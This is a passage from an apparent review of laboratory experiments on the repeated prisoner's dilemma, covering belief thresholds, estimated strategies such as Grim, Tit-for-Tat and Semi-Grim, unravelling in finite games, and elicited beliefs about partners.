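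Cooperation can be rare even when it is an equilibrium. Blonski and colleagues ran a game with g = 1, ℓ = 8 and δ = 0.75, where cooperation is an equilibrium but p* is 0.8, and by the seventh game at most 5 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation. In another experiment with g = ℓ = 1/3 and δ = 0.875, where p* is 0.05, 86 per cent did. Cooperation can also be uncommon when it is risk dominant, which requires p* to be at most 1/2. With g = 0.5, ℓ = 3.5 and δ = 0.875, p* is 0.35, and only about a third of subjects cooperated. In the pooled data, p* has no detectable effect above 1/2 by the fifteenth game, but below 1/2 cooperation is about 11 percentage points higher for each 0.1 decrease in p*.

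An alternative to p* is the distance of δ above the equilibrium threshold, and two of the 2011 treatments separate these measures. With a reward of 48 and δ = 0.5, δ is 0.42 above the threshold, while with a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75 it is only 0.35 above. Yet subjects cooperated more in the second treatment, 61 per cent of the time against 39, which is consistent with its lower p*. The existing data can't separate p* from a third measure, the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, because the two are almost perfectly correlated across treatments.

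Another complication is that a change in payoffs that makes cooperation less risky usually also changes how much money a subject loses by choosing the wrong strategy, and people may learn faster when mistakes are expensive. In June 2026, Andres and colleagues registered an experiment, *Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas*, that varies the cost of a wrong choice while holding g, ℓ and δ fixed.

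### Taking away the doubt

p* is supposed to work because people are unsure what their partner will do. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, tested this by changing the amount of doubt. They first added players. Suppose Anna will gain from cooperating only if all her partners play Grim, and a one-in-six chance of that is enough for her. With one partner, that partner must be 17 per cent likely to play Grim. With three partners who choose independently, each must be 55 per cent likely to. If Anna instead thought that all three would do the same thing, the extra players would make no difference. The assumption of independent partners predicted long-run cooperation better.

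They then took a game that was very unfavourable to cooperation, in which fewer than 1 per cent of players kept cooperating, and let players exchange messages freely beforehand. With messages, 95 per cent cooperated at the start and 80 per cent kept cooperating. The messages did not help when the researchers changed δ so that cooperation was barely an equilibrium. This is good evidence that doubt about the partner is what stops people from cooperating. It also shows that p* is of little use for predicting what players do when they can talk.

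In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), students and online workers played against a computer program that they knew played Grim. The payoffs made it best to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below. Only 1 to 3 per cent of subjects always did this. Between 10 and 26 per cent cooperated in the first round even at δ = 0.1, and about a quarter defected in the first round at δ = 0.7.

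Between 40 and 54 per cent of subjects made the hard-to-excuse mistake of cooperating at least once after they had already defected, when the program was certain to defect for the rest of the game. Each such move lost them 15 points and could gain nothing. Many others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently betting that the game was about to end. This is a mistake because a 70 per cent chance of another round after round 1 is still 70 per cent after round 10, so the reasons for cooperating at the start still hold. Yet subjects defected in this way more often as they gained experience.

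First-round cooperation responded more strongly to the continuation probability δ than it does when both players are human, so doubt about the partner matters. But some of the defection in games that favour cooperation, and some of the cooperation in games that don't, is probably error.

Kindness seems to explain less of this cooperation than long-run self-interest does. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let subjects choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. Subjects cooperated less in the last round, and few returned a partner's cooperation there. In another experiment, most subjects said they cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* challenges this view, because its experiments found high levels of cooperation when prosocial people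 played only with each other. These results may be compatible. People sorted this way meet more cooperators, and each such meeting makes them more willing to cooperate next time, so a modest difference in character could lead to a large difference in cooperation.

Cooperation can also change when the payoffs stay the same. In *Unity Through Rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen put pairs of players into a contest with other pairs. Winning earned them nothing, but these pairs cooperated more than pairs playing alone. The value of p* was the same in both cases.

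### Which strategies people use

Experimenters can see subjects' moves but not their strategies. If two people cooperate in every round, nobody can tell whether either would have punished a defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore list candidate strategies and assume that each subject uses the same one in every game, with occasional slips. They then find the share of subjects using each strategy, and the rate of slips, that make all the observed moves most likely. Each subject must play many games, so that someone who usually meets cooperators will sometimes meet a defector. If the list omits a popular strategy, the method wrongly assigns its users to the most similar strategy on the list.

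In a later experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette instead asked subjects to specify a plan, which the computer then played for them. They used the stage game from their 2011 experiment. The table gives the percentage of subjects who chose each of three strategies.

| δ | Reward for mutual cooperation | p* | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | Grim never pays | 53 | 6 | 5 |
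| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 47 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 25 | 36 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.22 | 14 | 17 | 39 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 12 | 35 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 22 | 6 | 25 |

The plans agree broadly with the estimates from ordinary play. These three strategies accounted for most subjects in 15 of the 17 treatments in six papers, five that estimated strategies from ordinary play and the one that asked for plans. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, also used plans. Their 394 students chose from a list of ten, and the results reproduced the main features of ordinary play. One difference was that cooperation in the most favourable games did not rise with experience.

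Theory does not easily explain two of the results. Tit-for-tat is popular even though its punishments are not credible between rational players. Hardly anybody uses win-stay, lose-shift, which has credible punishments if δ is high enough and did very well in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

### Do people reciprocate?

Breitmoser (2012) disputes this account in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*. Tit-for-Tat and Grim players should never cooperate just after a partner has exploited them, yet people often do. The table shows how often players cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move listed first. The third row is the 2011 treatment with a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75.

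| | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average subject, 2011 experiment | 93% | 44% | 51% | 12% |

In most treatments, people cooperate about equally often after exploiting a partner and after the partner has exploited them. Breitmoser calls this pattern Semi-Grim. Because an average could hide differences between people, he also estimated individual strategies, and he classed 87 per cent of subjects in this treatment as Semi-Grim.

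Such behaviour can be an equilibrium. In the running example at δ = 0.75, suppose Ben always cooperates after mutual cooperation, two-thirds of the time after one player has defected, and one-third of the time after both have. If Anna cooperates now, she loses 1 point, but Ben becomes one-third more likely to cooperate in the next round, which is worth 0.75 to her. If he does, he also becomes more likely to cooperate in the round after that, and so on. Her gains of 0.75 + 0.19 + 0.05 + … add up to exactly the 1 point she loses, so she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every situation, and willing to randomise as Ben does.

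Equilibria of this kind exist only when δ is above (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), which is also the threshold for risk dominance. Breitmoser thinks this is why that threshold predicts cooperation.

People do answer cooperation with cooperation, so "no reciprocity" is too strong a name for this pattern. In the table, subjects who had just cooperated did so again 93 per cent of the time if their partner had also cooperated, and 44 per cent if not. Subjects who had just defected cooperated 51 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. Breitmoser denies that people respond differently to being exploited than to exploiting someone, as a Tit-for-Tat player would.

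Dal Bó and Fréchette answered that five simple strategies (the three in the earlier table, Always Cooperate and suspicious Tit-for-Tat) fit most games perfectly, without allowing for mistakes. Once subjects had played four games, these strategies fitted 84 per cent of play in games longer than one round. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most pairs soon settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, where a Semi-Grim player behaves much like other players.

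In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) let subjects build strategies that could randomise. The 124 students chose a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The computer followed these rules for them in the last 40 of their 60 games. At the end, 67 per cent were using a strategy with some randomness, but nobody had built an exact Semi-Grim strategy. The most common random strategies resembled Tit-for-Tat, with more cooperation after exploiting a partner than after being exploited. Between the two stages of 20 games, subjects moved away from random strategies and towards Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Defect.

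Although two-thirds of these strategies were random, the five simple strategies fitted 69 per cent of the final games exactly, so a good fit does not rule out randomising. Romero and Rosokha also applied both sides' estimation methods to moves whose underlying strategies they knew. With a list of non-random strategies, the method sorted people who randomised into the nearest simple strategy. With Breitmoser's list, Semi-Grim appeared to be one of the most popular strategies, although no one had built it.

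The rules people write may not match how they play when they choose move by move. Romero and Rosokha's subjects played ten games before writing any rules. In those games they cooperated 35 per cent of the time after a partner had exploited them and 45 per cent after exploiting a partner, which is not far from Semi-Grim. In the last 20 games, the first figure was 12 per cent and the second was still 45. Writing a rule gives people time to think about how to treat a defector, and the rule affects many rounds, so it may be harsher than their choices on the spot. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and still found Semi-Grim play. They divide subjects into defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators, and the two cooperating groups differ mainly in how often they cooperate in round 1.

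### When moves go wrong

In the experiments described so far, the computer carried out every move as the player intended. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), it sometimes carried out the opposite move. If this happens to 5 per cent of moves, two Grim players have only a 36 per cent chance of getting through ten rounds without an error to punish. If each instead punishes only after the partner defects twice in a row, there is a 96 per cent chance that neither starts punishing in those ten rounds.

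Many subjects became more patient. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, the successful strategies in treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate against a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that they tried to return to cooperation after punishing a partner. In Breitmoser's figures for three treatments of the same experiment with the same payoffs, subjects cooperated after mutual defection 7 per cent of the time in the treatment without errors, and 16 and 25 per cent of the time in the two treatments with errors. A 2016 replication by Colin Camerer and colleagues succeeded, according to FORRT's entry on the paper in an online atlas of replications.

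A defector can exploit a lenient player for longer, so leniency is worthwhile only if enough of the other players are cooperators who defected by accident. Even with experience, subjects used a wide variety of strategies, which Fudenberg and colleagues take as a sign that the subjects had not fully learned how the others were playing.

### What random termination leaves out

The games in the pooled data lasted only 3.1 rounds on average, so most of the evidence is about how strangers begin rather than how they treat each other in long relationships. Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel partly solved this problem by having subjects play in blocks of several rounds. Subjects learn only at the end of a block whether the game had already ended, and they earn nothing for rounds after the end. Experimenters can then observe longer sequences of play, though the size of the effects depends somewhat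 on the method.

The experimenter also chooses the partners. Subjects can't ask about a partner's past, look for a better partner or leave a bad one, all of which could reduce the risk that p* measures.

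## Laboratory games with a known last round

When subjects know how many rounds they will play, backward induction predicts defection in every round. Many subjects cooperate at first anyway and stop near the end, as they did in Dal Bó's four-round games. They may be building a reputation, as in the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, where a selfish player imitates Tit-for-Tat to keep a doubtful partner cooperating. They may not reason back from the end, or may not expect their partners to. Or they may like cooperating with someone who also cooperates. Because all three explanations could account for cooperation that collapses near the end, experimenters have tried to tell them apart by varying players' experience, the stakes in each round and what players know about each other.

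### Two experiments that disagreed

In a study published in 1986, Selten and Rolf Stoecker had subjects play 25 games of ten rounds, each with a new partner. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel describe the results in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the last five games, 96 per cent of pairs cooperated until one player defected, and both players defected from then on, compared with 18 per cent of pairs in the first five games. The average round in which subjects intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. Selten and Stoecker inferred these intentions partly from written comments, and the set of subjects they could include changed from game to game, so the trend is less certain than it looks.

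They explained it with a simple learning rule. A player whose last partner defected first sometimes plans to defect one round earlier in the next game, and a player who defected before the partner sometimes plans to defect one round later. In this account, players don't think about reputation or about what their partner is thinking.

Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each subject made 200 choices in one of four treatments.

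| Treatment | What each subject played |
|---|---|
| Strangers | 200 one-round games |
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds |
| Computer0 | As Partners, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the partner was a Tit-for-Tat program |
| Computer50 | As Partners, with a 50 per cent chance that the partner was a Tit-for-Tat program |

Subjects cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 lay between them and did not differ significantly from each other. By the end of the experiment, subjects in all the ten-round treatments cooperated more than 60 per cent of the time in the first round of a game and less than 10 per cent of the time in the last.

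The ranking is what the 1982 model predicts, but Computer50 is a weak test of it. Mutual cooperation paid 7 each, mutual defection paid 4 each, and a lone defector got 12 while the partner got 0. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth trying if the partner is at least 15 per cent likely to reciprocate, and the program alone made that 50 per cent likely. A selfish subject could therefore see that cooperating was worth trying without considering what a human partner believed. The treatment shows that people respond to the chance of meeting a reciprocator, but not that they imitate one.

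The strangers cooperated even though they had no reputation to build, but they did so less than 30 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds. Andreoni and Miller describe this cooperation as steady over the 200 rounds and conclude that the population contains a significant number of altruists. They call this "homemade altruism" because subjects bring it with them to the laboratory. If Andreoni and Miller are right, the suspicion that sustains cooperation in the 1982 model is largely correct.

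In Andreoni and Miller's Partners treatment, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. Their subjects seemed to learn to cooperate for longer, while Selten and Stoecker's learned to defect sooner.

### Learning to use thresholds

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects, including Andreoni and Miller's but not Selten and Stoecker's. They found that both kinds of learning happen at once.

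Beginners switch back and forth between cooperation and defection, but with experience they settle on threshold strategies. In Andreoni and Miller's data, the share of play that fits some threshold strategy rose from 29 per cent in the first game to 79 per cent in the last. Across the five experiments combined, it rose from 52 to 79 per cent. Cooperation in the first rounds increases as players drop their stray early defections. Meanwhile, players who have settled on a threshold move it earlier, because the best reply to a partner who will defect from round 8 is to defect from round 7.

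The average round of first defection can rise even when pairs that get past the first round stop cooperating sooner. Suppose that in early games cooperation breaks down in round 1 for 40 per cent of pairs and in round 8 for the rest, so the average is 5.2. If in later games it breaks down in round 1 for only 10 per cent of pairs and in round 7 for the rest, the average rises to 6.4.

Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 212 students, who each played 20 or 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds. Both stage games paid each player 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the easy game, a lone defector got 63 and the partner 22, while in the difficult game they got 87 and 5.

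The design depends on adapting the belief threshold p* to a known length. The calculation is the same as for an open-ended game, except that two Grim players earn H each in a game of H rounds instead of 1/(1 − δ). This gives

p* = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

This is the same p* as in an open-ended game that lasts H rounds on average. The formula ignores that a Grim player could always gain by defecting in the last round, so it measures how risky cooperation is, not what a fully rational player would do.

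| Stage game | Rounds | p* | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 1.00 | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult | 8 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% |
| Easy | 4 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% |
| Easy | 8 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% |

Embrey and colleagues conclude that longer games produce more cooperation mainly because length makes cooperation more valuable, rather than because it is harder to reason back through more rounds, as many researchers had supposed. If the older explanation were right, cooperation would be higher in the difficult eight-round game than in the easy four-round game, which has the same p*. The two rates were equal in the first 15 games. In later games the rate was 12 points higher in the eight-round game, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three sessions of each treatment, the study could have missed a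 moderate effect of length itself.

Unravelling is clearest in the easy eight-round game. As subjects played more games, cooperation in the last round fell from the start. In the second-last round it rose briefly and then fell, and in the third-last it rose for longer before falling. Among pairs that got past round 1, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games. Yet cooperation in the first round was still close to 90 per cent in the final games. An inability to count rounds can sustain cooperation among simple automata, but it does not explain the subjects' behaviour, because they cooperated in only about 3 per cent of last rounds in the later games.

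### Does cooperation unravel completely?

Thirty games were too few to answer this, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject separately and used it to simulate many more. A player in the model gives a weight to each strategy a partner might use: every threshold strategy, Tit-for-Tat and suspicious Tit-for-Tat. After each game, the player shrinks all the old weights by a personal factor and adds 1 to the weight of the strategy that best matches what the partner did. The player then estimates what each strategy would earn if partners used the strategies in proportion to these weights, and tends to choose one that does well. The choice is partly random, and the player may also make mistakes in carrying it out, which can become less likely with experience.

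Simulations covered 100,000 sessions for each treatment, some of them 1,000 games long. In three of the four treatments, cooperation soon fell to low levels. In the easy eight-round game it kept declining, but so slowly that first-round cooperation stayed above 80 per cent even after long experience. Payoffs accounted for most of the difference. When the simulated subjects from the easy eight-round game played the difficult one instead, their cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 games. In the easy game, people who cooperated for too long lost little money, so they had little reason to change. This fits Radner's idea that players settle for nearly the best payoff.

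The simulations extend far beyond the data. For the eight-round games, Embrey and colleagues estimated 15 parameters per subject from at most 240 choices, and they acknowledge that cooperation might settle above zero.

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) directly observed players as they gained long experience, in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 weekdays in August 2015. The 94 who finished played about 375 games each. The payoffs gave g = ℓ = 1, so p* was 11 per cent.

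For about a week, first defections came earlier each day. After that, Mao and colleagues detected no further day-to-day change, and the overall cooperation rate never fell below 84 per cent. They identified 36 players who, in at least 80 per cent of games after the first week, never defected before their partner did. These players earned significantly less than the others every day from the second day on. In a survey at the end, 33 of them said they had deliberately resisted the temptation to defect first.

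A calculation with the payoffs from this experiment (5 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, 7 and 1 when only one defects) shows how such a minority can stop the unravelling. Suppose 40 per cent of players never defect first and everyone else defects from round 9. Anna earns 13 points over the last three rounds if she defects from round 8, and at most 12.6 on average if she waits, so she defects earlier. But if everyone else defects from round 7, Anna earns 19 points over the last five rounds by defecting from round 6, and an average of 19.8 by waiting until round 10. Waiting earns her 4 points less against most partners but 8 more against the 40 per cent, so she no longer gains by defecting earlier than the others. Without the resilient cooperators, she would always earn more by defecting one round before everyone else.

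Mao and colleagues simulated a population of such learners and found similar results. With no resilient cooperators, the learners came to defect in every round. With 40 per cent resilient cooperators, most learners defected only in the last few rounds, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. The critical share of resilient cooperators was about 10 per cent.

Embrey and colleagues found a smaller role for cooperative individuals, because removing the most cooperative subjects from their simulations only modestly sped up the decline. They let every simulated subject respond to experience at a rate estimated from 30 games or fewer, whereas Mao and colleagues assumed in their simulation that resilient cooperators never change.

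The stable outcome resembles the 1982 model, because selfish players cooperate for most of the game in response to a cooperative minority. But this minority is real and large, and the others seem to have learned about it from experience and need not be trying to mislead anyone. It is also unclear from the experiment why the 36 cooperated. Some mentioned their partner's welfare or fairness, others thought they would earn more in the long run, and some gave no reason. Each daily session had fewer than 60 people, so players could guess that they would meet the same partners again, and some may have cooperated to influence how the group behaved later.

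### Do players imitate reciprocators?

*Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier tests of the reputation model, which had mixed results. In 1988 Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt studied an investment game in which they set the payoffs of a few second-movers so that these players would rather honour trust than abuse it. The other second-movers behaved much as the model predicts, assuming first-movers believed that 17 per cent of them preferred to cooperate without special pay. The same figure predicted behaviour in new sessions with no specially paid players. But when John Neral and Jack Ochs changed the payoffs in a similar game, players responded in the opposite direction to the model's prediction.

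Cox and colleagues tested the model by removing uncertainty about the other player's type. They used Andreoni and Miller's payoffs in a ten-round game in which one player moves first in every round and the other replies. The 264 subjects played five games, each with a different partner, without knowing that anyone would see their record. They then played five more with new partners. In one treatment, both players in these later games saw each other's full record from the first five. In the control treatment, only the second-mover saw the other player's record.

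Under the 1982 model, a second-mover whose record contains an unprovoked defection has no reputation left to protect, so both players should defect from the start.

| Cooperation in the second five games | Control | Both records shown |
|---|---|---|
| First-movers | 53% | 61% |
| Second-movers, when the first-mover cooperates | 68% | 73% |

The increase is only weakly significant, but there is no sign of a collapse. The records of 38 second-movers mostly showed either early defection or cooperation followed by a late betrayal, but only 10 of these players mostly defected from the start in the later games. Among first-movers who had usually opened with defection, 19 of 26 switched to opening with cooperation when they could see the partner's record, compared with 10 of 31 in the control.

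Cox and colleagues propose a simpler model instead. Each player expects the partner to reciprocate until some round and then defect, and chooses the best reply without asking whether a rational partner would behave that way. Suppose a first-mover thinks all 11 possible stopping points, including never cooperating and never stopping, are equally likely. If her partner has always reciprocated so far, she expects reciprocation with probability 2/3 in the second-to-last round and 1/2 in the last. Cooperating pays 7 if the partner reciprocates and 0 if not, while defecting pays 4, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the probability of reciprocation is at least 4/7. She therefore cooperates in every round except the last.

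In this model, a partner's record helps a player predict how long the partner will cooperate. A pessimist who sees that the partner has usually cooperated for seven rounds becomes more willing to start cooperating. An optimist who sees a record of early defection should stop sooner. The trusting first-movers did, cooperating for about three rounds with second-movers whose records showed mostly early defection, and for about six when they could not see such records.

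This is the strongest evidence against the 1982 model, at least in the version with a Tit-for-Tat type. It does not rule out every kind of reputation, because a record of cooperating until round 8 might convince a partner that the player is a type who always cooperates until then. Cox and colleagues also can't rule out that subjects rewarded partners for treating others well. Their explanation fits an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, in which teams of two discussed each move. Team-mates wrote about defecting one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same. Cox and colleagues report that the messages contained no sign of teams trying to pass for an irrational player.

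### Starting small

*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) assumes that people differ in how much they like to cooperate. Some always want to, some never do, and the rest want to if their partner is likely enough to cooperate too. Cooperating early then raises the partner's estimate of a player's willingness to cooperate, which makes the partner more likely to cooperate later. This is close to the second model that Kreps and colleagues sketched, in which some players might enjoy mutual cooperation.

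An experiment tested this with 110 students, who each played 20 two-round games and never met the same partner twice. In a round with stake x, each player either took x points or gave the partner 3x points. These are the payoffs of the running example multiplied by x. The two stakes always added up to 10, but the split changed from game to game.

Suppose a selfish player plans to defect in round 2 and is deciding whether to cooperate in round 1. Cooperating costs the first stake but brings in three times the second stake if the partner copies the move. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner is a copier is at least the first stake divided by three times the second. The table shows this minimum chance alongside what the students did.

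| Stakes in rounds 1 and 2 | Chance of a copier needed | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | Never worthwhile | 17% | 38% |
| 7, 3 | 78% | 16% | 22% |
| 5, 5 | 33% | 42% | 14% |
| 3, 7 | 14% | 67% | 13% |
| 1, 9 | 4% | 78% | 8% |

Players earned most when the stakes were 4 points in the first round and 6 in the second, about 35 per cent more than when all 10 points depended on the second round. Starting with a smaller stake helped, but not if it was so small that the first round barely mattered. Andreoni and Samuelson's model had predicted that the best second stake would be larger than the first, but not by how much.

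The first-round figures support the idea that people cooperate as an investment, but they fit both a selfish player who expects some partners to copy cooperation and a player who enjoys cooperating. When both rounds had something at stake and both players cooperated in round 1, both cooperated again in round 2 in only 11 per cent of cases. Much of the early cooperation was therefore strategic.

The second-round figures show that selfishness is not the whole explanation, since no selfish player cooperates in the last round. They also depart from Andreoni and Samuelson's model, which predicts more cooperation in the first round than in the second. When the second stake was 1 point, players cooperated in 38 per cent of second-round choices, twice the first-round rate. People may be kinder when they give up little by it, or they may be less attentive when little is at stake. The experiment cannot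 distinguish between these explanations.

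## Measured beliefs and fitted learning models

A subject who defects in round 7 of an eight-round game may expect the partner to defect too, or may expect cooperation and want to exploit it. Because the move is the same either way, some experimenters ask subjects what they expect. Others look for a learning rule that connects subjects' experience with their next move.

### Paying for honest answers

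Subjects have little reason to think hard about a question that earns them nothing, so experimenters pay more for more accurate answers. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked students in each round how likely their partner was to cooperate, and the answer determined the student's chance of winning a fixed prize. In the usual version of this method, the chance of missing the prize is the square of the error. If Anna thinks Ben is 70 per cent likely to cooperate, her chance of missing the prize is 9 per cent if he cooperates and 49 per cent if he doesn't.

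| Anna's answer | Chance of winning if Ben cooperates | Chance of winning if Ben defects | Overall chance, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Anna has the best chance of winning if she reports her real belief, whatever it is. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because the prize is always the same size. If she were paid in cash according to her error, she might answer 50 per cent out of caution, to be sure of the amount. But an answer 10 points away from her real belief lowers her chance of winning by only one percentage point, so stated beliefs are rough measurements.

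A more serious worry is that asking people for their beliefs changes how they play. *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2020) cites an experiment by Rachel Croson in which subjects cooperated less in a one-round game if she asked for their beliefs. Aoyagi and colleagues therefore let their 302 students play four games before mentioning beliefs. From then on, students reported their beliefs in each round after choosing their move and before seeing their partner's. First-round cooperation did not change detectably when the questions began. In the games with a known end, cooperation also matched that in an earlier experiment by Embrey and colleagues, which used the same payoffs but did not ask about beliefs.

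### Beliefs about the partner's next move

Half the sessions used Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game. The other half used the same payoffs with a continuation probability of 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. The belief threshold p* is therefore the same in both games, and slightly more than 80 per cent of experienced subjects cooperated in the first round of each. The findings below come mostly from the last few games of each session.

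Averaged over rounds, subjects' beliefs were within one percentage point of the true cooperation rate in the finite game and within two points in the first eight rounds of the open-ended game. Within a game, subjects who cooperated in round 1 and whose partner defected lowered their estimate of the partner's cooperation by more than 40 points on average.

Subjects also took the end of the game into account. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they thought their partner was more than 95 per cent likely to cooperate in round 8 if the game was open-ended, but less than 60 per cent likely if it was finite. Both groups had seen the same moves, so the difference must come from knowing when the game would end. This is strong evidence that people who cooperate early in a finite game have not simply overlooked its last round.

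Subjects expected cooperation in the finite game to collapse later than it did. In pairs that had cooperated so far, beliefs about round 6 were right to within a point, but beliefs about round 7 were 13 points too high. Subjects foresaw only about 60 per cent of the drop between the two rounds. The error persisted with experience because cooperation in round 7 kept falling, and beliefs fell more slowly. In the open-ended game, subjects' main error was to underestimate first-round cooperation by 11 points.

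Subjects' estimates can be accurate on average even when individual estimates are poor. Aoyagi and colleagues checked whether each subject's estimate fell in the correct third of the scale (unlikely, uncertain or likely). In round 2 of the open-ended game, 80 per cent of estimates did, but only 29 per cent did among subjects whose partner had just exploited them.

Subjects were also not just reporting their experience in earlier games. In round 1, where that experience is easiest to use, 58 per cent of stated beliefs were more than 20 points away from the cooperation rate the subject had seen so far.

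### From moves to strategies

Beliefs about a player's next move can help reveal beliefs about their whole strategy. Suppose Anna thinks Ben uses Always Defect, Always Cooperate or Grim, and says before round 1 that he is 60 per cent likely to cooperate. She must therefore give Always Defect a probability of 40 per cent. In round 1 she defects and he cooperates, which rules out Always Defect. If she now says he is 10 per cent likely to cooperate, she must think Always Cooperate is one-ninth as likely as Grim, because a Grim player would defect in response to her defection. Her original beliefs were therefore 6 per cent Always Cooperate and 54 per cent Grim.

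Aoyagi and colleagues applied this reasoning to ten strategies. They first worked out which strategy best fitted each subject's moves, then estimated the beliefs of all the subjects who used the same one. These are some of the results for the finite game:

| Strategy used | Estimated share of subjects | What its users expected of others |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect from round 6 | 8% | 99% defect from round 7 |
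| Cooperate, then defect from round 7 | 30% | 43% defect from round 7, 39% from round 8, 18% play Grim |
| Cooperate, then defect from round 8 | 22% | 50% defect from round 8, 40% play Grim or a more lenient strategy |
| Always Defect | 12% | 75% defect from round 7 |

The second row helps explain why cooperation unravels so slowly. Suppose Anna holds these beliefs and is deciding whether to defect from round 6 or round 7. If Ben would cooperate beyond round 7, waiting gains her 12 points from one more round of cooperation. If he would defect in round 7, waiting loses her 12 points, because she misses the chance to defect first. She thinks the first case 57 per cent likely, so she waits. At just under 50 per cent she would defect from round 6, so an error of eight percentage points is enough to keep her cooperating for another round.

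Defecting from round 6 was the best reply to how the subjects actually played, but for about 80 per cent of them, the best reply to their own beliefs was more cooperative. The cooperative types hardly ever expected anyone to defect before they themselves did, much like the teams whose discussions John Kagel and Peter McGee recorded.

The 38 per cent of subjects who started defecting in round 6 or 7 had chosen the best of the ten strategies given their beliefs. Another 39 per cent had chosen one that, given theirs, earned 86 to 90 per cent of the best payoff. Always Defect was close to the worst choice for the subjects who used it, since they expected most others to cooperate for six rounds.

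In the open-ended game, most types' strategies were almost exactly best replies to their beliefs, although the beliefs differed widely. Tit-for-Tat players thought that 28 per cent of others played Grim, while Grim players thought that 80 per cent did. While two players cooperate, neither sees how the other would punish, so neither group has much chance to learn the true share. The main exception was the 11 per cent who always cooperated. They expected most others to do the same. A selfish player with that belief would always defect, so kindness could explain their choice.

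Some of these estimates rest on few people. In the open-ended game, for example, the method estimated that the strategy that punishes after two defections in a row had a 10 per cent share, but assigned only 1 per cent of subjects to it. The finding that most people choose well given their beliefs also leaves out slips, which made up about 6 per cent of moves. This may be why it seems so different from the result of the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, where few subjects played perfectly even though they knew they faced a Grim program.

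### Asking about strategies directly

Gill and Rosokha asked players directly for their beliefs over strategies. Their 394 students played 25 open-ended games with δ = 0.75 and the payoffs of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, choosing one of ten strategies for each game. In the first and last games, they also divided 100 per cent among the ten strategies according to how common they thought each one was. Before the first game, students practised against themselves and tried out pairs of strategies for five minutes, so the first beliefs came from people who understood the game but had not yet met an opponent.

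These first beliefs matched the actual choices fairly well on average, but they responded too little to the payoffs. When the reward for mutual cooperation was only 32, students expected more cooperation than there was, and 68 per cent of them chose a strategy that opens with defection. When it was 48, their beliefs were close to the truth, and 30 per cent chose such a strategy.

About a quarter of the students chose the best reply to their beliefs. Half came within 3.15 per cent of the best payoff, but Gill and Rosokha picked that margin so that exactly half would qualify. The difference in expected earnings is more informative. Students who qualified could expect to earn about 7 points more than the others, compared with an average of 128. In the game with the lowest reward, Always Defect was a good reply to the beliefs of 97 per cent of students. Optimists often missed this and cooperated.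 Their beliefs were somewhat wrong, but defecting would have earned them more even if the beliefs had been right.

Gill and Rosokha then grouped students with similar beliefs. The largest of the 35 groups contained 56 students who spread their beliefs almost evenly over the ten strategies. Several other groups put at least half the weight on Always Defect or on Always Cooperate, the two simplest rules.

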